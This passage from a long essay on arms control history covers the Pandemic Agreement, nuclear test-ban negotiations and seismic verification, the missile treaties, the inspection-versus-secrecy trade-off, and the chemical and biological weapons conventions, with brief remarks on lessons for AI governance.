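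The campaign did not stop either measure. Munoz Tellez (2025), of the South Centre, a research organisation for developing countries, considered the amendments a significant diplomatic achievement in the face of "deliberate misinformation about WHO overreach". The annex is late because of a dispute between governments that want the treaty. The American withdrawal weakens the exchange, because several of the largest vaccine makers are American. They could still sign contracts with WHO, but their government has no treaty duty to encourage them to do so.

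### How much of the experts' programme survived

The Independent Panel's main report, in May 2021, is a fair yardstick, because it set out what specialists wanted before governments began to bargain.

| What the panel proposed in 2021 | What governments put in the Agreement |
|---|---|
| A treaty within six months | Adopted after four years, still closed to signature |
| Power for WHO to publish outbreak information without a government's consent and send investigators at short notice | No such powers; each state runs its own surveillance |
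| $5–10 billion a year for preparedness, and far more in a crisis | A mechanism to coordinate funding, with no guaranteed sum |
| A council of national leaders to hold countries to account | A conference of member countries and a non-punitive review |
| Vaccines and know-how shared as a matter of course | A 20 per cent target that depends on the annex; voluntary transfer of know-how |

Governments kept most of the panel's subjects but removed the parts that would have let WHO act without their consent or committed them to a specific sum of money. This fits Haas's view that experts influence the form of a policy more than they influence states' willingness to follow them. Most of these parts would have been removed even without the sovereignty campaign, because China did not want to admit investigators at short notice and few finance ministries would promise billions a year to an international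 fund.

The panel is more positive about the result than this comparison suggests. *It's time to deliver a PABS Annex* (2026) called the improvements to the health regulations significant because they strengthened outbreak detection and improved access to money and medical products. The share of production in Article 12 also goes beyond anything governments had agreed for diseases other than influenza. It is the part of the Agreement most likely to change who gets a vaccine in the next pandemic, and the only part that companies would have to honour under contract.

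## Nuclear test bans and missile limits

Unlike the governments that argued over the Pandemic Agreement, the United States and the Soviet Union were preparing to fight each other during the Cold War, and each wanted proof that the other would keep any limit on nuclear weapons. In 1958 scientists from both blocs agreed on a network for detecting secret nuclear tests, but the treaty that followed in 1963 banned only the tests that were easy to detect. Governments adopted a complete ban in 1996, and nearly all of them observe it, although it has never taken legal effect. Limits on missiles took effect and lasted for decades, but the last of them expired in February 2026.

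### Fallout

In 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific showered a Japanese fishing boat with radioactive dust, killing one man and making several others seriously ill. Debris from a Soviet test fell on Japan later that year. Doctors and biologists, who could now see the long-term effects of the Hiroshima and Nagasaki bombs, warned that tests in the atmosphere were spreading the same hazard worldwide (Richards and Zavales, *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, 1996). The chemist Linus Pauling predicted more deaths from cancer, and in 1958 he gave the United Nations a petition from more than 9,000 scientists. In St Louis, volunteers collected children's milk teeth so that researchers could measure the radioactive strontium in them. Edward Teller, a physicist who had helped design the hydrogen bomb, replied that smoking shortened lives far more than fallout did.

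Fallout gave parents a personal reason to care about the arms race, but that reason applied only to tests in the open air. In September 1957 the United States exploded a 1.7-kiloton device called Rainier deep under Nevada (a kiloton is the force of 1,000 tonnes of TNT), and none of the radioactive products escaped. The weapons laboratories had developed the technique partly because they were tired of waiting up to three weeks for a safe wind. It also allowed them to keep testing without contaminating milk.

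### The Conference of Experts

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did too. It had finished a large series nine days earlier, and the Americans were about to begin one. Washington was under great pressure, according to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified American documents. President Eisenhower and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, agreed with the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, that scientists should first study whether anyone could police a ban.

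The conference met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August. According to *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*, an account by the CIA official Scoville, one Western team with members from the United States, Britain, France and Canada faced separate delegations from the Soviet Union, Czechoslovakia, Poland and Romania. The Americans sent scientists and three fairly junior diplomats as observers. The Soviet team included a senior diplomat, Semyon Tsarapkin, because Moscow regarded the meeting as a formality on the way to a treaty, whereas Washington saw it as a way to find out whether a treaty was possible.

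The experts had little trouble detecting tests in the air or the sea, which produce sound, radio waves and debris. A deep underground test produces only seismic waves, which earthquakes also produce. The only accepted way to tell them apart was the direction in which the ground first moved. An explosion pushes outward on all sides, so every distant station should first record upward movement, whereas an earthquake should first move the ground downward at some stations. Each side proposed a network of instruments.

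| Proposal | Size | What it was meant to achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet | 100–110 control posts | Detect tests in the air; existing earthquake stations would cover underground tests |
| American | About 650 stations | Identify 90% of underground events equal to 1 kiloton or more |
| British | 160–170 posts on land and ten ships | Identify 90% of underground events equal to 5 kilotons or more |

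The experts recommended a system based on the British design. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *What are the Prospects for a Nuclear Test Ban?* quotes their estimate that, even with this system, 20 to 100 earthquakes a year on land would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion. The West wanted inspectors to visit the site of every suspicious event, while the Soviets wanted a commission to decide each case, with a veto for each member. The experts left that question to the diplomats, although the system's value depended on the answer.

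### How new data undid the agreement

Formal talks began on 31 October 1958, and all three powers soon stopped testing. But the United States had exploded several more devices underground in the last weeks before the pause, in a series called Hardtack II, and the seismic records were discouraging. In January 1959 the chief American delegate told Tsarapkin that the agreed network would identify tests reliably only above about 20 kilotons, rather than 5. Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, told Congress that the number of earthquakes that could be mistaken for tests was probably 700 to 3,000 a year, rather than 20 to 100.

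American officials took the new data seriously because they had little other data. The experts had relied on a single explosion, Rainier. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records the leader of the American team explaining that the Hardtack measurements were considerably more reliable. On 22 January Macmillan told the House of Commons that the new information threw doubt on whether the system could detect small underground explosions (Hansard (1959)).

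Then Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, a military research institute, showed how a country might cheat on a test ban. If it exploded a bomb in a large enough cavity, the pressure on the walls would be too weak to crush the rock, and the seismic signal could shrink by a factor of up to 300, an effect called decoupling. An American panel thought a factor of ten was more realistic. Hans Bethe, a physicist who supported a test ban, presented the theory in Geneva. He recalled that the Russians "seemed stunned by the theory of the big hole", which implied that they would cheat on a massive scale.

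Soviet scientists replied with the legalistic objection that the Hardtack instruments were not the kind specified in 1958. They also raised a sound objection by pointing out that fewer than thirty of the stations that recorded the two largest explosions had the calibration needed to measure magnitude. Barth (1998), in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, found that the two sides' scientists disagreed along national lines about instruments, theories and data little more than a year after issuing a joint report.

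In 1960 the Americans proposed to ban underground tests only above seismic magnitude 4.75, and the Soviets accepted that threshold on condition that smaller tests also stopped for a time. The American formula for converting a test's yield Y, in kilotons, into magnitude m was

m = 3.9 + (2/3) log Y

For m = 4.75, log Y is 1.275, so Y is about 19 kilotons. But the relation between magnitude and yield depends on the rock. At the site in Kazakhstan that the Soviets later used for most underground tests, seismologists eventually found that m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y, so the same magnitude corresponds to only 2.5 kilotons. The proposed treaty would therefore have restricted Soviet testing far more tightly than anyone in Washington realised.

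The argument narrowed to the number of inspections a year on Soviet territory.

| Date | American position | Soviet position |
|---|---|---|
| Early 1960 | About 20 | No number |
| March 1961 | 20 | 3 |
| August 1962 | Fewer than the 12–20 proposed earlier | None |
| Winter 1962–63 | 8–10 | 2–3 |

Seismologists could not derive either side's final number of visits from data. The Americans wanted enough visits to deter cheating, and the Soviets saw every visit as a chance to spy on them. Richards and Zavales blame part of the trouble on governments asking technical experts whether a given risk of missing a test was acceptable, which is a political judgment.

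The pessimistic estimates were also wrong. By the early 1970s seismologists knew that roughly zero earthquakes a year in the Soviet Union and China resembled a five-kiloton test, where Romney had estimated 100 to 500. Earthquakes produce much stronger waves along the earth's surface than explosions of similar strength, often five to ten times stronger, so the relative strength of these waves distinguishes the two well. Researchers were publishing this finding in 1963, too late to affect the talks. Richards and Zavales estimate that the 1958 network, if governments had built it, would have been about ten times as sensitive as the United States said it needed in 1963.

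### The partial ban of 1963

The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and the next month exploded the largest bomb ever, at about 58 megatons. The nuclear powers carried out more tests in 1962 than in any other year, and scientists warned about radioactive iodine in milk. That October, the Cuban missile crisis frightened the American and Soviet governments into moderating their positions. The United States was also moving away from very large warheads, so its armed forces had less need to test in the atmosphere.

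By the spring of 1963, a complete ban appeared unable to win two-thirds of the Senate, however many inspections the Soviets accepted. On 2 July Khrushchev offered to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and for the first time did not insist on a pause in underground tests. Negotiators in Moscow finished the treaty in ten days. It had five short articles. It did not provide for inspectors, because each side could detect the banned tests with its own instruments from outside the other's territory.

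President Kennedy thought that he needed the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed forces, to win over the Senate. They named their price in four safeguards:

- a large programme of underground tests
- modern weapons laboratories
- readiness to resume atmospheric tests quickly if the Soviets cheated
- better means of detecting violations

Kennedy accepted all four. Glenn Seaborg, who ran the Atomic Energy Commission, later wrote that this support came "at a very heavy price for the cause of disarmament". Teller urged senators to reject the treaty anyway, and the director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory supported it only if underground testing continued vigorously. In September the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

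The treaty worked as a public health measure. Fallout dropped sharply, and even France and China, which had refused to sign, eventually stopped testing in the atmosphere, China last in 1980. But the treaty hardly slowed the weapons programmes. Over the next three decades, six countries carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. The concession also strengthened the opponents of a complete ban, since the laboratories now had a promise of continued testing to defend. Meanwhile, parents who had worried about contaminated milk had little reason left to campaign.

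### The Senate defeat of 1999

The United States last tested a nuclear weapon in 1992, and negotiations on a complete ban opened in Geneva two years later. The forum there works by consensus, and India refused to agree. The talks ended without unanimity in August 1996, and supporters took the text to the UN General Assembly, according to *30 years later* (2026) by IPPNW, an international doctors' movement against nuclear weapons. The Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) on 10 September by 158 votes to 3. President Clinton was the first to sign it, and he sent it to the Senate a year later.

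For two years Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, refused to hold hearings on the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty until the Senate had dealt with two other agreements he wanted to defeat. Meanwhile Jon Kyl, an Arizona Republican, quietly collected promises to vote no from more than the 34 senators needed to block the treaty. In July 1999 all 45 Democrats signed a letter demanding hearings, and one threatened to hold up other Senate business. On 30 September the Republican leader, Trent Lott, unexpectedly offered them a vote within two weeks, and they accepted before counting their supporters.

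The hearings lasted a few days, compared with about three weeks in 1963. Clinton had offered his own safeguards, including billions of dollars a year to maintain the weapons through computer simulation and laboratory experiments. The Joint Chiefs backed the treaty on those terms, as did 32 Nobel laureates in physics. But six former defence secretaries opposed it, and the directors of the three weapons laboratories gave it less support than the White House had hoped. They trusted the existing weapons but could not promise that simulation would replace testing indefinitely, and Paul Robinson of Sandia warned that other countries might gain from tests too small to detect. In the same month, newspapers reported that the CIA could not reliably monitor very small Russian tests, so doubts about detection emerged at a damaging time, as they had in 1959.

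Clinton then asked for a delay, and 62 senators signed a letter supporting one. Postponement needed unanimous consent, and a few Republicans refused to give it. On 13 October the treaty received 48 votes to 51, 19 short of the two-thirds it needed. Four Republicans voted for it, and no Democrat voted against it, though one voted "present". Many of the Republicans who voted no would probably have done the same after a longer debate, but some senators who wanted to postpone the decision had to vote against a treaty they might have accepted with conditions. The Senate had acquitted Clinton in his impeachment trial eight months earlier, and few Republicans wanted to give him a diplomatic triumph.

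Later evidence has also weakened the technical doubts of 1999. In 2012 a panel of the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, concluded that the country could keep its weapons safe and reliable without tests if it paid for the work. No president has asked the Senate to vote again.

### A ban that nobody has to obey

The CTBT takes effect only when 44 named countries have ratified it. Nine have not, including the United States, China, India, Israel and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. The WHO's treaty needs ratification by any sixty countries, so no single government can block it.

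The signatories went ahead with the monitoring system anyway. Their commission in Vienna is completing a network of 337 stations and laboratories that detect seismic waves, underwater sound, very low-pitched sound in the air and airborne radioactive particles. In 2006 the unfinished network detected North Korea's first test, which had a yield of less than a kiloton. The Brussels Times' *EU urges nuclear ban treaty ratifications as financial pressure mounts on inspections* (2026) reported that funding problems now threaten the work.

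The treaty's other tool, on-site inspections, can be used only after the treaty takes effect. In November 2026 about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia, rehearsed one in Namibia, searching for evidence that the organisers had planted (interview with the commission's head, Robert Floyd, in Kommersant's *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям* (2026)).

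Governments have also mostly stopped testing. Only India, Pakistan and North Korea have openly tested since 1996, and nobody has since 2017. The 1963 treaty was binding and its members kept it, but the number of tests stayed high. Judged only by its effect on testing, the CTBT did better, even though it binds nobody in full.

That habit came under strain in late 2025, when President Trump ordered the Department of War to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. In the podcast *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, arms control specialists Lewis and Stein (2025) pointed out that the Department of Energy does the testing, and that nobody could tell whether Trump meant explosions or missile launches. Russia threatened to resume testing as well, and both Russia and China denied Trump's claim that they were already testing (Lederer 2026, *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states'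 refusal to ratify test ban treaty*).

Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, said in his speech *The CTBT at 30* (2026) that by September 2026 the administration had taken no active step towards an explosive test that year, though he believed the White House was still exploring the option. The disputed cases are very small explosions, including a suspected Chinese one in 2020. On 30 September the NNSA (2026), the agency that runs the American weapons laboratories, set off conventional explosives underground in Nevada to improve its ability to detect such tests. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) described the experiment as imitating decoupling, the method of cheating that Latter had worked out in 1959.

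Kimball favours a 2023 proposal by a former head of the NNSA. The United States, Russia and China would bring radiation detectors to each other's subcritical experiments, in which scientists compress nuclear material without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction. Each country could then confirm that the others' experiments stayed subcritical, without waiting for the treaty.

### The case against missile defence

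Seismologists had tried to make a test ban verifiable. Another group of American specialists, including physicists, economists and mathematicians, studied which weapons made war more likely and concluded, surprisingly, that missile defences could be more dangerous than missiles. Suppose, with invented figures, that two rivals have 1,000 missiles each, and that a surprise attack would destroy 900 of the victim's. Interceptors that can stop 100 missiles are almost useless against a full attack, but they could stop the 100 the victim had left. The side with the interceptors might then be tempted to strike first in a crisis. Its rival would respond to the interceptors by building more missiles to overwhelm them.

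Adler traced how this argument travelled from American experts to the Soviet Union and into the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. Many of the experts advised the government. One of them, Jerome Wiesner, wrote that directing the staff of a 1950s civil defence study had convinced him that nothing could really protect Americans in a global nuclear war. Under Kennedy, several of the experts took government posts, and Wiesner became the president's science adviser.

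The argument reached Soviet scientists partly through the Pugwash conferences, which had brought together researchers from both blocs since 1957. Participants came as private individuals, but some Soviet members could speak to their leaders. The conferences had already been useful in the test ban talks. In 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists at Pugwash suggested sealed automatic seismic stations, and within months the Soviet government offered to accept some on its territory.

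Limits on missile defence took longer. In 1967 the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, told President Johnson that weapons which saved lives could not be the problem, but a few years later his government was pressing for strict limits on such weapons.

The American strategists also had help at home from people with no interest in their theory. In the late 1960s the government planned to put nuclear-armed interceptors near Seattle, Chicago, Boston and other cities, and residents protested against having warheads in their neighbourhoods. President Nixon moved the sites to remote missile fields, but in 1969 the Senate still split 50 to 50 on a motion to halt the programme. The burden fell on particular neighbourhoods, as it does when residents block apartment buildings, and this brought many voters to the side of an abstract argument.

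The ABM Treaty at first allowed each country two defended sites with up to 100 interceptors apiece. The limit later fell to one site. Satellites could check compliance. The Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to 2.

### The end of the missile treaties

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted thirty years. In December 2001 President George W. Bush gave the required six months' notice of withdrawal, arguing that the treaty prevented the United States from defending itself against states such as North Korea. Joining the treaty had required the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, but a president could withdraw from it on his own. A law passed by Congress is safer in this respect because a president cannot repeal it.

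The strategists' theory implied that Russia would now build more missiles. Instead, Russia and the United States quickly negotiated the Moscow Treaty of 2002, which committed each to cut its deployed warheads to between 1,700 and 2,200. *Future of Arms Control In Its Past*, from the American defence think tank CSBA, calls these the largest numerical reductions in any nuclear arms treaty and credits the goodwill that remained between the two sides. This counts against the theory but does not refute it, because the American defences were far too small to stop Russia's arsenal. In 2018 President Putin presented several new weapons designed to evade missile defences and blamed the American withdrawal for them.

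New START, signed in 2010, lowered the limit on deployed long-range warheads to 1,550 and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. To win Republican votes, President Obama promised about $85 billion over ten years to modernise the weapons complex, much as Kennedy had made concessions to win support for the 1963 treaty. The Senate approved New START by 71 to 26. Inspections stopped during the Covid pandemic, and in February 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its participation in the treaty's exchanges and inspections, according to the American Academy of Arts & Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*, which lists three other arms treaties that had already collapsed. The two governments had used New START's only permitted extension, of up to five years, in 2021. No treaty replaced it when it expired in February 2026, so, as with PAHPA, the expiry date alone was not enough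 to produce a successor.

### Ideas or interests?

Sceptics argue that states sign arms control treaties that suit them and that experts only supply the language to justify them. The test bans are good evidence for this view. France and China, which still needed atmospheric tests to develop their weapons, rejected the 1963 treaty, while countries that had finished most of their atmospheric testing accepted it. Even Bethe's panel of scientists, which first advised Eisenhower on a ban, argued that continued testing would erode the American lead. The same reasoning now supports restraint. The United States has carried out more than 1,000 tests and China about 45, so China would probably learn more from a new round. *Experts* (Losey, 2025) found specialists agreed that American tests would prompt other countries to test and let them catch up.

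*The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) extends the argument to missiles, holding that successful agreements have served several purposes at once. Supporters of the ABM Treaty could see it as a step towards disarmament, a more stable balance or an advantage for the United States. Nixon could want a treaty that limited Soviet defences and saved money on a programme the Senate might kill without accepting the strategists' theory. The historian James Cameron recounts that by 1985 Thomas Schelling, an economist and one of the theory's founders, thought arms control had "gone off the tracks" since the early 1970s. If the theory had driven the earlier treaties, it should have kept shaping arms control after them.

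Interests alone do not explain the timing, though. The Soviet Union had much the same interest in limiting American defences in 1967 as it did a few years later, but Kosygin did not see it that way. Haas's claim that experts help governments discover what they want fits this case better than it fits most others. Adler's study cannot show that Pugwash changed the Soviet position, since the Soviets could also see that the Americans were ahead in the technology and that matching them would be expensive. Ideas seem to have shaped what the two governments bargained over, while interests seem to have determined whether they signed and how long they stayed.

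*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, cites the argument that the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only after the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and saw a shared interest in keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons. If the same holds for AI, a broad agreement is unlikely until the leading states agree on what a stable balance would look like.

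### Checking a rival without exposing oneself

Two governments may fail to agree on an arms limit even when both want one. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) attributes this to the inspections a treaty requires. Inspectors must see enough to catch cheating, but they also see things that would help their own side in a war.

A simplified version of their model, with invented numbers, shows how the two demands can clash. Suppose that secretly building weapons is worth 30 to a country if it succeeds and costs it 20 if its rival finds out. If p is the probability of detection, the expected gain from cheating is

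30(1 − p) − 20p = 30 − 50p

Cheating is no longer worthwhile once p rises above 0.6, so inspections must be at least that good. But more thorough inspections also reveal more that the rival could exploit. Suppose the treaty is worth 9 to the rival, and abandoning it to exploit what its inspectors have learned is worth 12p. The rival will keep the treaty only while 12p is no more than 9, so p can be at most 0.75. Inspections with p between 0.6 and 0.75 satisfy both sides. If the inspected sites hold more valuable secrets, so that exploiting them is worth 20p, the upper limit falls to 0.45. No level of inspection then works, although both countries would prefer a treaty to an arms race.

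Coe and Vaynman's full model runs over many rounds and includes the cost and speed of arming. Surprisingly, if inspections in the model revealed only whether each side was complying, the two sides could always reach a deal, however strong the temptation to cheat, because they could make the inspections as thorough as necessary.

The theory fits the 1963 treaty closely. Each side could detect atmospheric tests from outside, so a ban on them needed no inspectors. A ban on underground tests seemed to need many, and the Soviets thought the inspectors would be spies. The mistaken earthquake estimates made this worse by raising the number of inspections the Americans believed they needed.

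Coe and Vaynman's best evidence comes from negotiations on the same subject before and after the means of checking changed. Talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964. Similar talks succeeded in 1972, when satellites could count missile silos without anyone's permission. In the early 1980s the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to enforce a ban on intermediate-range missiles, and the Soviets refused. American officials eventually realised that they could not accept Soviet inspectors in their own factories on those terms either. After 1985 the negotiators settled for narrower access, including a sensor at a missile factory that showed only whether a departing missile was of the banned type. The two countries signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 1987.

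Without such a device, American officials took Saddam Hussein's obstruction of inspectors in Iraq as proof that he was hiding weapons. Iraq had ended its weapons programmes by 1996, according to the American investigation after the 2003 invasion, but the obstruction continued. The sites inspectors most wanted to see included Saddam's palaces and the office that guarded him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to overthrow him.

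Fear of spying can also be an excuse. By the mid-1980s the Soviet leadership had concluded that its generals resisted inspections mainly to hide waste and incompetence, not to protect real military strength. The trade-off also cannot explain why the Senate rejected the CTBT in 1999, because the treaty's negotiators had already agreed on inspection rules that the nuclear powers were willing to sign. Coe and Vaynman respond that in such cases domestic opponents are strong because governments usually cannot accept inspections intrusive enough to satisfy them. That may be true of 1963, but in 1999 many senators objected to giving up American tests at all, and no inspection could have met that objection.

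The model also implies that limits on cyber weapons will be harder to check than limits on warships, which are larger, slower to build and easier to tell from civilian technology. A trusted third party can help by reporting only whether a country has complied, as international inspectors do for chemical weapons with industry's cooperation. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors measured neutron emissions to tell a banned Soviet missile, the SS-20, from a permitted one that looked identical. Any trained expert could repeat that measurement. Fujimoto and Benz argue that there is no comparable test for harmful behaviour in AI, because research into the inner workings of AI models does not yet produce evidence that the whole field would accept.

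## Chemical and biological weapons: one treaty with inspectors and one without

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, international inspectors visit ordinary factories, including those of American companies that lobbied for the treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. Governments negotiated for six and a half years to add them, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Coe and Vaynman argued that in arms control generally, inspectors who can catch cheating can also learn secrets. With chemical and biological weapons, many of those secrets belong to companies.

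Nearly every country belongs to both treaties. SIPRI's *Biological weapons and health security threats* counts 190 members of the biological one.

| | Biological Weapons Convention | Chemical Weapons Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Took effect | 1975 | 1997 |
| Staff | A support unit of a few people | An organisation in The Hague with its own inspectors |
| What members report | Yearly information on laboratories and outbreaks, which many do not send | Stockpiles, former weapons plants, and commercial plants that handle listed chemicals |
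| Factory inspections | None | Routine visits |
| If one member suspects another | It can complain to the UN Security Council | It can demand an inspection |

### Inside a factory inspection

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) sorts dangerous chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents, mustard gas and other substances with almost no peaceful use. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that have some commercial uses but are close to being weapons, such as thiodiglycol, which is used to make both ballpoint ink and mustard gas. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in huge quantities, such as phosgene, which armies used as a poison gas in the First World War and manufacturers now use to make plastics.

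1. A company that handles more than a set amount of a listed chemical reports it to its government, which passes the figures to the OPCW.
2. The OPCW chooses plants to visit and gives two to five days' notice.
3. Inspectors compare the plant and its records with the report and look for signs of Schedule 1 chemicals. A visit to a Schedule 3 plant normally lasts no more than a day.
4. The company may cover equipment or withhold papers that would reveal trade secrets, but it must then answer the inspectors' question in some other way. Negotiators call this managed access.

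Any member can also demand a challenge inspection of any site in another member country, though none ever has. The OPCW's governing council can block the inspection by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours.

### The chemical industry's bargain

In 1984 the Reagan administration proposed a draft treaty that would have let inspectors go almost anywhere at short notice. American chemical companies feared that foreign inspectors would learn their recipes, costs and customers. But the Chemical Manufacturers Association expected a ban sooner or later and preferred to help write it. Its specialists, led by Will Carpenter of Monsanto, advised American diplomats through the 1980s and met other delegations in Geneva. They pressed for short visits, strict rules on confidential information, and thresholds that exempted small users.

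Governments also rehearsed inspections at plants in their own countries. The United States held a trial in 1989 at an Akzo Chemicals plant in West Virginia. Negotiators learned from such trials what a team could find out from production records in a day or two, and what a company needed to keep confidential. Opponents of the treaty concluded from the American trials that companies stood to lose confidential information. The National Center for Public Policy Research's *The Case Against the Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997) made this argument, and added that as many as 8,000 companies might have to file new reports. The industry expected the treaty to affect about 2,000, according to *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*.

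The bargain protected the companies' secrets, their export markets and their reputation. The treaty cuts off trade in Schedule 2 chemicals with countries that stay outside, and the association estimated that American firms could lose up to $600 million a year in sales if the Senate rejected the treaty. That was only about 1 per cent of the industry's exports, so reputation probably mattered at least as much. Western firms had sold Iraq ingredients for the gas it used against Iran and the Kurds in the 1980s, and the industry wanted a clear line between its products and weapons.

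The chemical industry lobbied for the treaty even though it bore most of the costs, a situation in which Wilson's scheme predicts organised resistance. The treaty's supporters included the Chemical Manufacturers Association, which represented 193 companies with more than 90 per cent of American capacity for basic chemicals, and associations of small chemical producers, drug companies and biotechnology firms.

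### Why ratification still nearly failed

The Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and, in one poll, 84 per cent of the public also backed the treaty. *The Battle to Obtain U.S. Ratification of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Krepon, Smithson and Parachini, 1997) describes how the Senate almost rejected it anyway. The Clinton administration did little to promote the treaty while Democrats controlled the Senate, and after 1994 it needed Republican votes. A vote was due in September 1996, but Bob Dole, the Republican presidential candidate, came out against the treaty days beforehand, and the White House withdrew it.

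A deadline saved the treaty in the US Senate. On 31 October 1996 Hungary became the sixty-fifth country to ratify, so the convention would take effect on 29 April 1997 with or without the United States. The White House then began to campaign seriously for ratification. Jesse Helms, who would later hold up the nuclear test ban in the same way, refused to let the treaty out of his committee. In return for releasing it, he asked for a reorganisation of the State Department, among other things. Trent Lott, the Republican leader, also wanted Senate votes on changes to two other arms treaties.

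The head of the Chemical Manufacturers Association testified alongside Wayne Spears, who owned a Californian manufacturing company, at a hearing on 15 April listed in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997). The large chemical firms supported the treaty, while owners of smaller businesses complained of the burden. One chemical executive said that senators always seemed surprised that his industry supported the treaty.

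Nine days later the Senate approved the treaty by 74 votes to 26, seven more than it needed. Republicans split 29 to 26 in favour. Supporters had to accept 28 conditions in return. Krepon thought the one that forbids inspectors to take samples out of the United States for analysis was especially damaging, and he expected China, Russia and Iran to copy it. The White House had offered that concession before Republicans insisted on it. Companies hardly needed it, since the treaty already protected their samples.

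### What chemical inspectors could and could not do

Before the treaty took effect, only Russia and the United States admitted to having chemical weapons, although intelligence agencies suspected about two dozen countries of having programmes (Issues in Science and Technology's *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban*). Six more countries later declared stockpiles: India, South Korea, Albania, Libya, Iraq and Syria. Together the eight declared about 72,000 tonnes, more than nine-tenths of it Russian and American. Inspectors watched the destruction. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in July 2023, both after the final deadline of 2012.

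In August 2013, Syrian forces fired sarin, a nerve agent, into suburbs of Damascus, killing hundreds of people. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention only after the United States threatened air strikes in response. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries shipped out and destroyed within about a year. The inspectors could check what Syria had declared but could not search the whole country during a civil war, and they soon found gaps in the declaration. Syrian forces later dropped chlorine, which a stockpile ban cannot remove because industry uses it widely, and used sarin again in 2017.

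At first the inspectors could say that an attack had happened but not who was responsible. A joint UN and OPCW team could name those responsible from 2015 until Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017. In 2018 the OPCW's members voted, over Russian objections, to give the organisation its own team to name the attackers, and it has since blamed the Syrian air force for several attacks. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, which was a mild penalty for using chemical weapons on civilians. The government that replaced Bashar al-Assad after he fled in December 2024 has let inspectors look for what he hid.

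Russia is the harder case, because the OPCW had certified the destruction of its declared stockpile less than six months before somebody poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, in England with the nerve agent Novichok. In July 2026 Britain imposed sanctions on seven Russian scientists and two laboratories over that attack and the death of the opposition leader Alexei Navalny, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Britain Sanctions Russian Scientists Behind Chemical Attacks* (2026). Russia denies involvement in both. Helms's staff had publicised the Novichok programme in 1997 as a reason to reject the treaty. They were right that Russia might keep the programme, but an American refusal to join would not have stopped Russia. The convention got rid of the large arsenals built for the battlefield, but it has been much weaker against the small amounts needed for a poisoning.

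### The biological ban and the Soviet programme

By the time diplomats wrote the Biological Weapons Convention, President Nixon had already given up American germ weapons, partly because his advisers thought they had little military use. Few people saw much need for inspectors or thought inspection feasible. The treaty bans germs and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. Because the ban depends on purpose, vaccine research remains legal, but an inspector would have to judge intentions.

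The Soviet Union, one of the three official guardians of the Biological Weapons Convention, began expanding its weapons programme soon after signing. Much of the work took place at Biopreparat, an organisation that also made real medicines and vaccines. Tens of thousands of people worked in the wider programme. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people, and Moscow blamed contaminated meat. The United States could have complained to the Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there. The truth came out mainly through a scientist who defected in 1989 and President Yeltsin's admission in 1992.

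That year Russia agreed to exchange visits with the United States and Britain. Russian officials toured Pfizer sites in America in 1994, but the visits stopped before Western teams had seen Russia's military biological laboratories.

### Why germs are harder to inspect

Chemical inspectors can track quantities, because an army needs tonnes of nerve agent and the ingredients pass through a few known steps. Sarin and related agents break down into compounds with a carbon–phosphorus bond that few commercial chemicals contain, and traces can stay in the soil for years.

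Bacteria that divide every half hour multiply about a million-fold (2^20) in ten hours, so in principle a gram of starter culture becomes a tonne overnight. Real fermenters run out of nutrients long before that, and producers scale up in stages over days. Still, a country with a freezer of seed cultures and no stockpile could make weapons within weeks, and its declared stocks would give no sign of this.

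The equipment is also dual-use, since vaccine makers and weapons makers both need fermenters, centrifuges and freeze-dryers. Staff can sterilise the whole line between batches. In 1999 and 2000 a Pentagon project secretly built a small germ plant in Nevada from commercially available equipment and used it to grow a harmless relative of anthrax.

However, inspectors did help expose a biological weapons program in Iraq. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN teams investigated Al Hakam, a plant that Iraqi officials said made animal feed. They learned from suppliers that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient mixture that feeds bacteria, far more than its hospitals could use. Officials could not account for 17 tonnes, and in July 1995 Iraq admitted making biological agents. But the inspectors had years of access that Iraq could not refuse after its defeat, and no government would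 grant as much by choice.

### The protocol that failed in 2001

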